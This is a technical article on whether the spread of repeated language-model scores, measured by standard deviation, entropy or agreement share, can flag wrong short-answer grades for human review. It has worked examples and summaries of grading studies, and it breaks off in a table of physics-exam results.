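# The spread of repeated language-model scores as a confidence signal in short-answer grading

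## How a language model grades a short answer, and why its score can change

Automated short-answer grading uses software to score written answers that range from a phrase to a few sentences. Such answers give fuller evidence of what a student understands than multiple choice does, but marking them by hand is slow. Since 2023, many researchers have tried grading with general-purpose language models, which are programs that generate text and can grade answers to a question without first being trained on marked answers to it. The models' grades are sometimes wrong. They also vary, so a model may give the same answer 2 points on one run and 3 on the next.

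If a teacher has the model score each answer several times, the spread of the scores (how much they differ, measured for instance by their standard deviation) may serve as a confidence signal. The teacher accepts the grade where the scores agree and marks the answer by hand where they do not. The method works only to the extent that the grades that vary are also the wrong ones.

### What the model receives and returns

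A short-answer question comes with a point scale and a rubric that lists what an answer must contain to earn points. *Balancing Cost and Quality* (Funayama, Sato and colleagues, 2022) defines the task as giving each answer a whole number from 0 to N, where the rubric normally sets N. One example in the paper asks students to list and describe four major steps in protein synthesis, starting with mRNA leaving the nucleus. The rubric awards 1 point for one or two key elements. A student who followed the mRNA to the ribosome but then confused the codons received 1 point.

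Other rubrics break the points into yes-or-no items. In *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, by Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026), the model receives a question, a student's answer and a single rubric item, and returns "yes" or "no". In *Using Large Language Models to Assign Partial Credit to Students' Explanations*, Chen and Wan (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-4o grade written explanations of physics problems on three items at once, with an output such as 1, 0, 1. The format affects which differences a spread can detect. Chen and Wan point out that 1, 0, 1 and 1, 1, 0 both add up to 2 points. Two runs can therefore give the same total, and so a standard deviation of zero, while crediting different items.

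In Chen and Wan's study, the prompt (the text the model receives) contained the physics problem, the rubric, grading instructions, and the student's explanation. The instructions asked the model to reason about each rubric item, grade it 0 or 1, and end with a list of the three grades. Chen and Wan left out a reference answer because earlier studies had found that including one could make the grader less accepting of other correct phrasings. They sent each answer to the model in a separate call, so no grade could influence the next. A script then looked for the list of grades and repeated the call if it found none, which happened 3 to 10 times per 100 answers.

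### Token sampling, temperature and top-p

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a digit. At each step, the model computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The software converts the logits to probabilities, draws one token at random according to those probabilities, and adds it to the text. The next step starts from the lengthened text, so each draw depends on all the earlier ones.

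Two settings shape the draw. Temperature, T, enters where logits become probabilities. In the formula that Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, give, the probability of token i with logit uᵢ is

P(i) = exp(uᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / T)

with the sum running over the whole vocabulary. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's own probabilities as they are. Lower values shift probability towards the tokens that were already likely, and higher values spread it out. The formula breaks down at T = 0, where by convention the software simply takes the most likely token at every step (greedy decoding).

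Top-p, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced as nucleus sampling, removes unlikely tokens altogether. The software keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, then rescales those probabilities to sum to 1. Without this cutoff, the tens of thousands of improbable tokens in a vocabulary have enough combined probability to make a text incoherent.

Suppose a model is about to write a score from 0 to 3, and the T = 1 column below shows its own probabilities for each score. The other columns are calculated from these.

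| Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 1, top-p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0 |

Five runs in six would give a score of 2 at the lowest temperature, but fewer than half would at the highest. The student's answer is the same in every column, so part of any spread comes from the settings. A standard deviation of 0.5 points at one temperature therefore need not mean the same as 0.5 at another.

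### How the explanation moves the score

Two runs can diverge before the score token as well as at it. Chen and Wan put the reasoning before the grade because the model predicts each token from all the earlier ones, so the grade then depends on what the explanation contains.

In one of their problems, students had to find the speed of a ball launched by a spring. The spring's energy is zero once the ball has left, and some students left that term out of the final state. In a number of these cases, GPT-4o treated the omission as an error in its explanation and graded accordingly. In a hypothetical case, the omission might be treated as an error in 70% of the explanations the model could write for such an answer and as acceptable in the other 30%, with each explanation almost always leading to the matching grade. The final 0 or 1 would then look almost certain within any single run, but ten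 runs would still split about seven to three.

In symbols, with x for the prompt, r for an explanation and s for a score,

P(s | x) = Σᵣ P(r | x) · P(s | x, r)

An answer's repeated scores are samples from the distribution on the left. Their spread reflects variation in both the explanations and the score token, and the scores alone are not enough to tell how much comes from each.

When the output format puts the score before the justification, the justification cannot affect the score. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) uses this format for essay answers from a Thai bar examination, with the model giving a score and then a one-paragraph justification. Any reasoning the model generates before the formatted output can still affect the score.

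How much a score changes between runs also depends on how the rubric combines its items. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark in which language models judge research submissions rather than student answers, requires every relevant rubric element to pass. If the judgment on a single element changes between runs, the verdict can reverse. In a rubric that adds up points, the same change moves the total by one point.

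### From repeated scores to a decision

The whole procedure has five steps.

1. Have the model score the same answer n times in separate runs, at a temperature above zero.
2. Take the mean or the modal score (the one that occurs most often) as the grade.
3. Compute the spread of the n scores.
4. Compare the spread with a threshold fixed beforehand.
5. Accept the grade if the spread is at or below the threshold. Otherwise escalate the answer, that is, send it to a human grader.

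Suppose a model scores each answer five times, and a teacher accepts the modal score if the standard deviation is below 0.5 points. An answer with the scores 2, 2, 1, 2, 2 has a standard deviation of 0.4, so the teacher accepts the 2. An answer with the scores 1, 3, 2, 1, 3 has a standard deviation of about 0.9, so it goes to a human. It also has no single modal score, because 1 and 3 each appear twice. Chen and Wan, who ran GPT-4o five times at temperature 0.8, settled such ties by taking whichever outcome came first in their data table.

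Studies differ in the measure they use at step 3. *AI-assisted Automated Short Answer Grading of Handwritten University Level Mathematics Exams* (Liu, Chatain and colleagues, 2024) used the standard deviation of the repeated scores. Chen and Wan used entropy, which is zero when all runs agree and largest when every run gives a different outcome. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues used the agreement share, the fraction of runs that gave the most common score. A higher agreement share means more agreement, so with this measure answers below the threshold, rather than above it, go to the human.

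None of these measures can catch a consistent error, which is a wrong grade that the model gives in all or nearly all runs. The spread of the scores is then close to zero, so the procedure accepts the grade. Extra runs do not help either. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay grading, found that averaging repeated calls made scores more stable but not more accurate.

Both halves of the procedure are older than its use with generative models in grading. Funayama and colleagues trained BERT, a language model that classifies text instead of writing it, on answers that humans had already marked. They took their confidence signals from the trained model, the simplest being the probability it gave to its chosen score. On a separate set of marked answers, they looked for the confidence threshold that accepted the most machine grades while keeping the overall error within a limit that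 the examiners would set. Answers below the threshold went to human graders. In simulations on English and Japanese data, the error on new answers stayed near the limit in most settings. The repeated runs come from Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, who sampled 40 chains of reasoning per problem and took the most common final answer. This raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on a set of school mathematics problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. They also found that accuracy was higher where more of the chains agreed, and proposed low agreement as a sign of low confidence. They argued that correct reasoning, however varied, tends to end at the same answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different ones. This is plausible for arithmetic but less obvious for grading, where many differently worded explanations can share one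 misreading of the rubric.

### What counts as a wrong grade

Testing whether spread can identify wrong grades requires knowing which grades are wrong, and human graders do not always agree. In Chen and Wan's data, two human graders gave identical marks on all three rubric items for only 70% to 74% of the answers, depending on the problem. For the hardest problem, the original pair, a grading assistant and an experienced instructor, had matched on 62.3%, and the researchers replaced the assistant with a second instructor.

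Human graders can also score the same work differently on different occasions. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) reports that one assessor accidentally marked the same essay twice, four days apart, and gave scores that differed by one point on four of nine criteria. In *Integrating LLMs for Grading and Appeal Resolution in Computer Science Education* (2025), two people and two models graded a programming question on two occasions. Repeated runs of one model configuration agreed more closely than a single person's two sessions did, though closer agreement does not mean the scores were more correct.

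Researchers use different standards to judge whether a machine grade is wrong. Many treat one set of human marks as correct, as *Artificial-Intelligence Grading Assistance for Handwritten Components of a Calculus Exam* (2025) does with the decisions of teaching assistants. Others have graders agree on a consensus mark. Chen and Wan call a machine grade potentially wrong only if it differs from both human graders. The choice of standard changes the measured error rate a good deal. On Chen and Wan's first problem, with 96 answers, the modal machine grade differed from one human on 21.9% of the answers, from the other on 28.1%, and from both on 13.5%.

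Noisy human marks also make a confidence signal look worse than it is, because a confident and correct machine grade counts as an error whenever the human mark is wrong. Funayama and colleagues split their questions by how well human graders agreed. Under the strictest error limit, the share of answers the machine could grade was about twice as large for questions with high agreement. They suggest that faulty marks had pushed the confidence threshold higher than it needed to be.

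### Terms for judging a confidence signal

Coverage is the fraction of answers whose model grade the procedure accepts without human review. A procedure can reach full coverage by accepting every grade, so coverage means little without the error rate among the accepted grades. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues therefore report coverage at a fixed risk, which is the largest share of answers a grader could automate while keeping, say, 90% of the accepted grades correct. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs*, plot the full trade-off between coverage and accuracy as an accuracy-rejection curve, which shows how accurate the remaining grades are as the least confident ones are sent to humans.

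AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen correct grade has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose a smaller standard deviation means higher confidence, and three correct grades have standard deviations of 0, 0 and 0.4, while two wrong grades have 0.4 and 0.9. The correct grade has the smaller standard deviation in five of the six possible pairs of a correct and a wrong grade, and ties in the other, so the AUROC is 5.5/6, or about 0.92.

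Calibration is the match between stated confidence and observed accuracy: of the grades held with 80% confidence, 80% should be right. Expected calibration error puts a number on the mismatch. The analyst sorts the grades into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

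If 60 of 100 grades have a confidence of 1.0 and 48 of them are right, the gap between confidence and accuracy in that bin is 0.2. If the other 40 have a confidence of 0.6 and 24 are right, the gap in their bin is zero. The expected calibration error is the average gap weighted by the number of grades in each bin, which is (60 × 0.2 + 40 × 0) / 100 = 0.12.

An agreement share already lies between 0 and 1, so an analyst can put it straight into this formula. A standard deviation is measured in points on the grading scale and is not a probability of being right. The analyst can compute its AUROC without converting it, because AUROC depends only on how the grades are ranked. To measure its calibration, however, the analyst must first use human-marked answers to work out how often grades with a given spread are correct.

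## What the standard deviation of repeated scores measures

### The formula

Suppose a model scores one answer n times and gives the scores x₁ to xₙ, with mean m. Their standard deviation (SD) is

SD = √( (1/n) · Σᵢ (xᵢ − m)² )

The standard deviation (SD) is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean, expressed in points on the grading scale. Squaring gives extra weight to scores far from the rest. If n − 1 scores are identical and one lies d points away, the SD is d·√(n − 1)/n. With five runs, a single stray score gives an SD of 0.4 if it is one point away and 0.8 if it is two points away.

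Many programs divide by n − 1 instead of n when calculating the SD. The n runs are a sample of the scores the model could give, and they lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the mean of all possible runs. Dividing by n − 1 corrects the average squared distance for this, and makes the SD 12% larger with five runs and 5% larger with ten. If every answer has the same number of runs, the choice does not change how the answers rank, so the AUROC stays the same, but it can move an answer across a threshold. The scores 2, 2, 2, 3, 3 have an SD of 0.49 with n and 0.55 with n − 1, so with a threshold of 0.5 the teacher accepts the grade in the first case and escalates the answer in the second. The figures below were calculated by dividing by n.

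The SD also depends on the scoring scale. *Grading Assistance for a Handwritten Thermodynamics Exam using Artificial Intelligence* (2024) set its SD limits at one and three exam points. One point is a quarter of the scale on a question worth 4 points but a twentieth on a question worth 20. To use a single threshold for both questions, an analyst can divide each SD by the question's maximum score.

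### Comparing the SD with other measures of spread

If a model scores an answer ten times on a scale from 0 to 4 and gives it a 3 every time, the scores have a standard deviation of 0 and an agreement share of 1.

Another answer received five 2s and five 3s. The mean is 2.5 and every score is half a point from it, so the SD is 0.50. The agreement share is 0.5.

The remaining answer received nine 3s and one 0, for a mean of 2.7. Nine scores lie 0.3 points from the mean and one lies 2.7 points away, so the average squared distance is (9 × 0.09 + 7.29)/10 = 0.81 and the SD is 0.90. The agreement share is 0.9.

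Suppose one answer receives nine 3s and a 0, and another is split evenly between two adjacent scores. A teacher who reviews answers with an SD above 0.6 would review the first and accept the grade for the second. A teacher who reviews answers with an agreement share below 0.8 would do the opposite. The SD depends on how far apart the scores are, so a single distant score can make it large. The agreement share is the fraction of runs that give the most common score, so it is low when many runs differ from that score, even by one point.

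Neither rule is better in every case. If the single 0 was a mistake, the modal score of 3 may be right, and a teacher using the SD would review an answer that needed no attention. If the 0 reflects a serious flaw that the other nine scores do not, a teacher relying on the agreement share would accept a score that is much too high. For the evenly split answer, if the right score is 2 or 3, the teacher could accept either and be off by at most one point.

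Three more measures appear in the literature. The simplest is the number of distinct scores. The gap between the two commonest scores is the share of runs that gave the modal score minus the share that gave the runner-up. Entropy uses the share of runs, pₖ, that gave each score k:

H = −Σₖ pₖ · log₂ pₖ

Entropy grows as the runs spread more evenly over more scores. Researchers usually divide it by a maximum so that it ranges from 0 to 1, but they choose different maximums. Chen and Wan divide by log₂ n, the entropy when all n runs give different scores. In *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency* (2024), Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues divide by the logarithm of the number of distinct answers that occurred, then subtract the result from 1 to get a confidence.

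The table shows the measures for the three answers and for a fourth, which received five 3s, three 2s and two 4s. Both normalised columns measure uncertainty, so a higher value means less agreement.

| Ten scores | SD | Agreement share | Distinct scores | Gap | Entropy in bits | Divided by log₂ of runs | Divided by log₂ of distinct scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten 3s | 0 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 (by convention) |
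| Five 2s, five 3s | 0.50 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Nine 3s, one 0 | 0.90 | 0.9 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| Five 3s, three 2s, two 4s | 0.70 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.2 | 1.49 | 0.45 | 0.94 |

The agreement share, the gap and the entropy rank answers in the same order when the runs contain only two distinct scores, but their rankings can differ when there is a third. The evenly split answer and the answer with three different scores both have an agreement share of 0.5. The three-score answer looks a little more certain by the gap, because 3 is more common than 2. By entropy, it looks less certain if the analyst divides by the logarithm of the number of runs, and more certain if the analyst divides by the logarithm of the number of distinct scores.

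Lyu and colleagues proposed the gap because the other two measures each have a weakness. The agreement share depends only on the most common answer, so it is the same whether the remaining runs all give one other answer or are spread over several. Entropy counts every answer, so many rare answers can dominate it. The researchers tested all three measures on mathematical and other reasoning questions, with 40 runs per question. No measure was best for every model, and they recommended the gap as a safe default. Each answer was simply right or wrong, so the tests do not show whether the distance between two grades matters.

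A threshold set for one form of entropy must be converted before it is used with another. Chen and Wan used five runs and a threshold of 0.4. Their normalised entropy is 0.31 when four of the five runs agree, 0.42 when three agree and the other two share a different outcome, and higher for every more divided pattern. Their threshold therefore escalates an answer only when fewer than four runs agree, which is equivalent to an agreement share below 0.8. Under the normalisation of Lyu and colleagues, a split of four to one has an entropy of 0.72, so a threshold of 0.4 would escalate every answer on which the runs disagree.

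### Whether grades are numbers

Among these measures only the SD depends on the distance between scores, and some researchers think it should not. Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertain Is the Grade?*, argue that grades are ordered labels. A 3 is better than a 2 and a 2 is better than a 1, but nothing guarantees that the two steps are the same size. On this view, subtracting one grade from another is invalid, and so is any measure built on such differences. Their benchmark accordingly compares the number of distinct scores, the agreement share, entropy, the gap, and several measures of how far the model's written explanations differ. It leaves out the SD. (Entropy had the best average rank.)

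The objection matters in practice because the spacing between grades can change which answer has the larger SD. An analyst might make the step from 2 to 3 on the scale above four times as large as the other steps if it marks the difference between a misconception and real understanding. The order of the grades would not change, but the evenly split answer would now have an SD of 2.0 and the answer with a single 0 would have an SD of 1.8, so their ranking would reverse. The agreement share and entropy of both answers would stay the same.

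The objection is strongest where the scores are labels for categories. In one of the datasets that Li and colleagues use, from a 2013 SemEval shared task, 3 means the answer is correct, 2 that it is partially correct, 1 that it contradicts the reference answer and 0 that it is irrelevant. It is hard to say why the distance from "contradictory" to "irrelevant" should equal the distance from "partially correct" to "correct".

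On an exam, though, teachers add points. In Chen and Wan's course, the instructor multiplied each rubric item's score of 0 or 1 by its point value and added the results to get a partial-credit mark. Zhao and Li (2026), in *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring*, likewise have models rate five aspects of an answer from 0 to 4, then average or add the ratings. Adding points gives each one the same effect on the student's total, though it does not prove that each stands for an equal amount of understanding. A student who gets 0 instead of 3 loses three times as many points as one who gets 2 instead of 3, and the SD reflects that difference. Li and colleagues themselves judge the measures partly by mean absolute error, which requires subtracting one grade from another.

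Haas and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction*, offer a compromise between entropy, which ignores the order of the grades, and variance (the square of the SD), which assumes equal steps between them. On a scale from 0 to 4, five scores of 0 and five of 4 have the largest possible SD, 2.0, but an entropy of only 1 bit. Two runs at each of the five possible scores have the largest possible entropy, 2.32 bits, but an SD of 1.41.

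One of their measures cuts the scale between each pair of neighbouring grades. At each cut it takes the share of runs above the cut, q, and computes q(1 − q). The sum over all cuts is the uncertainty:

U = Σₖ qₖ · (1 − qₖ)

For the evenly split answer, only the cut between 2 and 3 divides the runs, and U is 0.25. For the answer with nine 3s and a 0, three cuts each contribute 0.9 × 0.1, so U is 0.27. The answer with three different scores has the highest U, 0.37, whereas the SD is highest for the answer with the single 0. U also equals half the average distance between two scores drawn at random from the runs. It therefore still counts each step as one unit, but a single distant score has less weight than in the SD because U does not square the distance.

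Haas and Hüllermeier compared the measures on 23 datasets of tabular data, such as wine ratings, using groups of ten decision-tree models. They withheld the least certain predictions and examined the errors among the rest. In results pooled across the types of uncertainty they studied, the measures that depend on distance were significantly better at reducing the average size of the errors. The measures did not differ significantly in reducing the number of wrong predictions. They also did not differ significantly for total uncertainty, the type closest to a plain spread of predictions. The results apply to language-model grading only by analogy, but they suggest that the SD is more useful to a teacher who wants to avoid large errors than to one who only counts wrong grades.

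### Right-or-wrong grades and totals of several items

If an answer can only be right or wrong, there is only one distance on the scale, and the dispute disappears. Let s be the agreement share, and code the modal grade as 1 and the other as 0. The mean is then s. A share s of the runs lies 1 − s from the mean, and a share 1 − s lies s from it, so the average squared distance is

s(1 − s)² + (1 − s)s² = s(1 − s)

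and SD = √(s(1 − s)). Coding the grades the other way round gives the same result. As s falls from 1 to 0.5, the SD rises steadily from 0 to 0.5, so the two measures rank answers identically. Findings about the ranking of yes-or-no grades by agreement share, such as those of Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues, therefore carry over to the SD without loss. The AUROC is the same, and so is the accuracy at any given coverage. Only the threshold needs converting: an agreement share of 0.9 corresponds to an SD of 0.30, 0.8 to 0.40, and 0.6 to 0.49.

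The equivalence no longer holds when a grade is the total of several yes-or-no items, because runs that credit different items can reach the same total. If five runs credit items one and three and five credit items one and two, the SD of the totals is 0. Chen and Wan calculated entropy on the full pattern of items, which gives 1 bit in this example. Computing the SD separately for each item can also capture the disagreement.

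An item worth w points adds w²·s(1 − s) to the variance of the total if the items vary independently. An item worth 4 points on which one run in ten disagrees has an SD of 1.2 points, compared with 0.5 for a 1-point item on which the runs split evenly. The SD of a total therefore gives more weight to items worth more points, whereas the agreement share on each item shows where the runs are most divided.

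### Less room to vary near the ends of the scale

Grades cannot fall below 0 or rise above the maximum, M, and this limits the SD. Any score x between 0 and M satisfies x² ≤ Mx. Averaging over the runs shows that the mean of the squared scores is at most Mm. The variance equals the mean of the squared scores minus m², so it is at most Mm − m², and

SD ≤ √( m(M − m) )

For a given mean, the standard deviation (SD) of scores between 0 and M is largest when every run gives either 0 or M. On a scale from 0 to 4, the maximum SD is 2.0 for an answer with a mean score of 2, 1.73 for a mean of 3 and 0.62 for a mean of 3.9. If a teacher reviews only answers with an SD of at least 0.7, no answer with a mean above about 3.87 will be reviewed.

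Ordinary variation shrinks near the ends of the scale as well. Suppose chance raises a model's score by one point in 20% of runs and lowers it by one point in another 20%. An answer that usually gets a 2 then has an SD of 0.63. An answer that usually gets a 4, the maximum, can't score higher, so the runs that would have raised its score stay at 4 and the SD is 0.40. The agreement share also shows less variation, rising from 0.6 to 0.8.

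A fixed SD threshold therefore tends to escalate middling answers more often than very good or very bad ones. This may be what a teacher wants, since partly correct answers can be hard to judge. But it can also make the SD look like a better signal of errors than it is. If a model makes most of its mistakes on middling answers, a large SD may predict wrong grades only because it predicts middling grades, which a teacher could find from a single run. An analyst can test for this by checking whether the SD still predicts errors among answers with similar mean scores.

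Dividing the SD by its upper limit overcorrects. An answer that receives nine 4s and one 3 has an SD of 0.30 and a limit of 0.62, for a ratio of 0.48. An answer that receives five 2s and five 3s has a ratio of 0.26. Ranking answers for human review by this ratio would put the nearly unanimous answer ahead of the evenly split one.

### What a handful of runs can miss

Each run costs money and time, so most graders use few of them. The spread of a few scores is only a rough estimate of how much the model's scores would vary over many runs. Suppose a model would give some answer its usual score in 80% of runs and another score in the remaining 20%. The chance that all n runs give the usual score is 0.8ⁿ:

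| Number of runs | Chance that all give the usual score |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 0.01 |

With five runs, a third of such answers would look perfectly certain. In *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (2026), two OpenAI models graded 171 solutions three times each. The SD was 0 for 77% of the solutions with GPT-4.1-mini and for 73% with o3-mini. Some of these solutions would probably have received different scores over more runs.

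The share of unanimous answers is not enough to describe a grader. In the same study, the two models had similar shares, but the average SD was 0.083 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.319 for o3-mini. When scores varied at all, o3-mini's varied much more. Dividing each average SD by the share of solutions whose scores varied gives about 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini and 1.16 for o3-mini.

The SD is especially hard to estimate when deviations are rare but large. Suppose a model gives an answer a 3 in 90% of runs and a 0 in 10%. The SD over a very long series would be 0.90, but five runs can never produce that value. There is a 59% chance that five runs include no 0, which gives an SD of 0, and a 33% chance that they include exactly one, which gives 1.2. With two or more 0s, the SD is usually about 1.5.

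The effect of a threshold also depends on the number of runs. If a teacher escalates every answer whose scores show any disagreement, an answer that gets its usual score in 95% of runs has a 23% chance of being escalated with five runs and a 64% chance with twenty. A threshold tuned on five runs therefore needs tuning again for twenty.

The error in the observed share of runs that give the usual score shrinks with the square root of the number of runs. For an answer whose true share is 0.8, the typical error is 0.18 with five runs and 0.09 with twenty, so halving it takes four times as many runs. Li and colleagues, who used five runs to keep costs down, warn that entropy in particular can fluctuate until the distribution of scores settles. Still, Lyu and colleagues found that confidence on their reasoning questions became noticeably better calibrated with as few as three to five runs.

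### Variance, bias and the errors that repetition leaves

Even an exact SD, from an unlimited number of runs, covers only part of a grader's error. Let t be the score an answer deserves, x the score from one run, and μ the average over all the runs the model could make. Then

E[(x − t)²] = E[(x − μ)²] + (μ − t)²

The expected squared error equals the variance plus the squared bias. The variance comes from differences between runs, and its square root is the SD. The bias is the difference between the model's average score and the right score, t. Computing the SD does not require t, which makes it convenient but also means that the SD alone gives no information about bias.

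An answer that deserves 1 point but gets a 3 in all ten runs has an SD of 0. If further runs would also give a 3, the variance is 0, the squared bias is 4, and all of the error is bias. If the answer with nine 3s and one 0 deserves a 3, and those proportions hold in the long run, its variance is 0.81 and its squared bias is 0.09. Its SD is the largest of the three original examples, but its most common score is correct.

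Averaging repeated scores reduces their variance but not their bias. The expected squared error of the mean of n independent runs is the variance divided by n, plus the squared bias. If a model gives a 3 nine times in ten and a 0 otherwise, and the correct score is 3, the expected squared error is 0.90 for a single run and about 0.17 for the mean of ten. No number of runs can bring it below the squared bias of 0.09.

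*On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026) examines how well language models check their own outputs, and splits the models' ranking errors into variance and bias. As the models used more computation, the variance fell steadily, but some bias remained. The paper suggests that the bias includes a judge's preference for its own outputs or for an output in a particular position.

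In *Towards Reliable LLM Grading Through Self-Consistency and Selective Human Review* (Korthals, Akrong and colleagues, 2026), three models scored the answers of 46 students to 130 open questions and coding exercises, 20 times each. Scores from single runs were substantially too low. Taking the majority score of 20 runs reduced this bias but did not remove it. A majority vote can reduce bias when the stray scores fall mostly on one side of the usual score, but not when the usual score is itself too low. For example, if nine runs give a 3 and one gives a 0, the average is 2.7 but the majority score is 3.

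Comparing several models can reveal bias that one model's SD does not show. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, had three models judge the same outputs. Over ten runs, the average SD within one judge was between 0.043 and 0.054, depending on the criterion, while the SD across the three judges was between 0.100 and 0.221. On faithfulness to the source, Mistral-Large-3 gave an average score of 0.898 and GPT-4o Mini gave 0.823. At least one of these averages must be wrong, but rerunning either model would mostly produce similar scores again.

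In educational measurement, the SD of repeated scores captures one kind of reliability. *Learning-Aware Reliability Estimation for Tutor Skill Assessment Using Large Language Models* (Borchers, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes reliability as the stability of scores over repeated or similar measurements. It distinguishes reliability from validity, which is whether a test measures what it is meant to measure, and from agreement with human graders. Reliability also covers other kinds of consistency. For example, the paper's figure of 0.733 for open-ended questions scored by GPT-4 describes how consistently different sets of questions rank test-takers, not how much GPT-4's score for a single answer changes between runs.

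Zhao and Li measured stability and accuracy on 996 answers to science questions, with three runs for each of three models. They reported the intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when scores differ much more between answers than between runs. DeepSeek was the most stable model, with a correlation of 0.992 for the average of three runs, against 0.977 for GPT, but it was no more accurate than GPT. When they converted the scores to right-or-wrong grades, DeepSeek matched the dataset's official labels on 84.0% of the answers and GPT on 84.5%.

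The intraclass correlation can also be high when the scores for individual answers vary a good deal between runs. GPT gave exactly the same score in two runs for only about 36% of the answers, but the correlation was still high because scores differed far more between good and bad answers than between two runs on the same answer. The correlation describes the whole set of answers, so a teacher deciding which ones to escalate needs the spread of scores for each answer.

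Averaging repeated scores removes much of the variance from the accepted grade, so much of the remaining error may be bias. The teacher uses the SD to decide which grades to check, but it can identify wrong averaged grades only if bias tends to be larger on answers whose scores vary more. An ambiguous answer, or one the rubric does not cover, could both split the runs and pull their average away from the right score. But the model can also make a consistent error, which produces bias with little or no spread. How often each happens depends on the model, the question and the rubric, and only a comparison with human marks can show it.

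## Exam studies that test whether spread predicts wrong grades

Liu and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether the standard deviation (SD) of repeated scores identifies wrong grades, using a mock exam in first-year university mathematics. Their result is easy to misread because the figure others quote from it is not the share of wrong grades that the SD identified.

### What an accuracy of 0.69 means

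Fifty-four students let the researchers use their handwritten answers to nine questions on topics such as integrals and Taylor series. GPT-4V, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that reads images, transcribed each page several times at a temperature of 0.7. GPT-4 then graded each transcription five times at the same temperature, so an answer could have up to 25 scores. The SD of these scores reflects differences between transcriptions as well as between gradings. If GPT-4V read a digit as 1 in some transcriptions and as 7 in others, the scores could vary even if GPT-4 always gave the same text the same score.

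Liu and colleagues graded each answer with the mean of its scores, rounded to the nearest value that the question allowed. They accepted the grade if at most one allowed value lay within one SD of the mean. Suppose a question allows half points and the mean is 1.21. With an SD of 0.23, the one-SD range runs from 0.98 to 1.44 and contains only 1.0, so the rule accepts a grade of 1.0. With an SD of 0.31, the range contains both 1.0 and 1.5, so the answer goes to a human.

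This rule is lenient. If 13 scores are 1.0 and 12 are 1.5, the mean is 1.24 and the SD is 0.25. The range ends just below 1.5, so the rule accepts a grade of 1.0 even though the runs are split almost evenly. The rule also accepts a grade whenever all the scores fall on two neighbouring values, unless they split exactly in half, which is impossible with 25 scores. Only answers with more widely scattered scores can be sent to a human.

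Liu and colleagues counted a decision as accurate if the rule accepted a right grade or escalated a wrong one. Averaged over six questions, it did so for 69% of all grades. Chen and Wan cite this result as an average accuracy of 0.69 in identifying wrong grades, which could be misread as the share of wrong grades that the SD caught. Liu and colleagues left the other three questions out of the average because more than 90% of the answers to them had earned no points. On those three, the rule had an accuracy of 0.93 or 0.94.

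A teacher who accepted every grade would be accurate, in this sense, 59% of the time on the six questions, because the model was right that often. The SD rule added about ten percentage points. Of the grades it accepted, 60% were right, almost the same as the share among all grades. The table gives the results by question, with the last column calculated from the other three.

| Question | Right before filtering | Accepted | Right among accepted | Share of wrong grades escalated |
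|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 84% | 79% | 47% |
| 3 | 54% | 94% | 55% | 8% |
| 5 | 21% | 43% | 9% | 50% |
| 6a | 53% | 92% | 57% | 16% |
| 6b | 68% | 83% | 71% | 25% |
| 6c | 90% | 100% | 90% | 0% |
| All six, weighted equally | 59% | 83% | 60% | 30% |

The rule escalated 17% of the grades to humans and caught about 30% of the wrong ones. Escalating 17% at random would catch 17% of them, so the SD did carry some information. Much of the advantage comes from question 5, where most of the grades were wrong and the rule escalated 57% of the answers. It caught only 50% of the wrong grades on that question, slightly worse than chance. It clearly beat chance only on question 1. No question had more than 54 answers, so a few students could change any of these percentages noticeably.

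On average, 27% of all grades were both accepted and wrong. Liu and colleagues considered the grading unfit for high-stakes exams and called for more reliable confidence measures. In one trial, they also tried to have GPT-4 report its own uncertainty by letting it answer "I am not sure", but it never did.

### Why most wrong grades escaped in the physics study

Chen and Wan's test had cleaner input because the students typed their explanations. GPT-4o graded 96, 83 and 77 answers to three physics problems, five times each at a temperature of 0.8. The test measured spread as normalised entropy and used the threshold of 0.4, which escalates an answer if fewer than four of the five runs agree.

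According to the paper's abstract, an instructor who reviews 10% to 15% of the answers can find about 40% of the potentially wrong grades. The detailed results show a slightly higher workload. With the best prompts, the instructor would review 17.7%, 10.8% and 16.9% of the answers to the three problems and catch 46%, 43% and 38% of the wrong grades, respectively. The following totals convert these percentages to counts and add them up across the three problems.

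| Agreement among the five runs | Answers | Wrong grades | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five agree | 188 | 11 | 6% |
| Four agree | 29 | 8 | 28% |
| Three or fewer agree | 39 | 14 | 36% |

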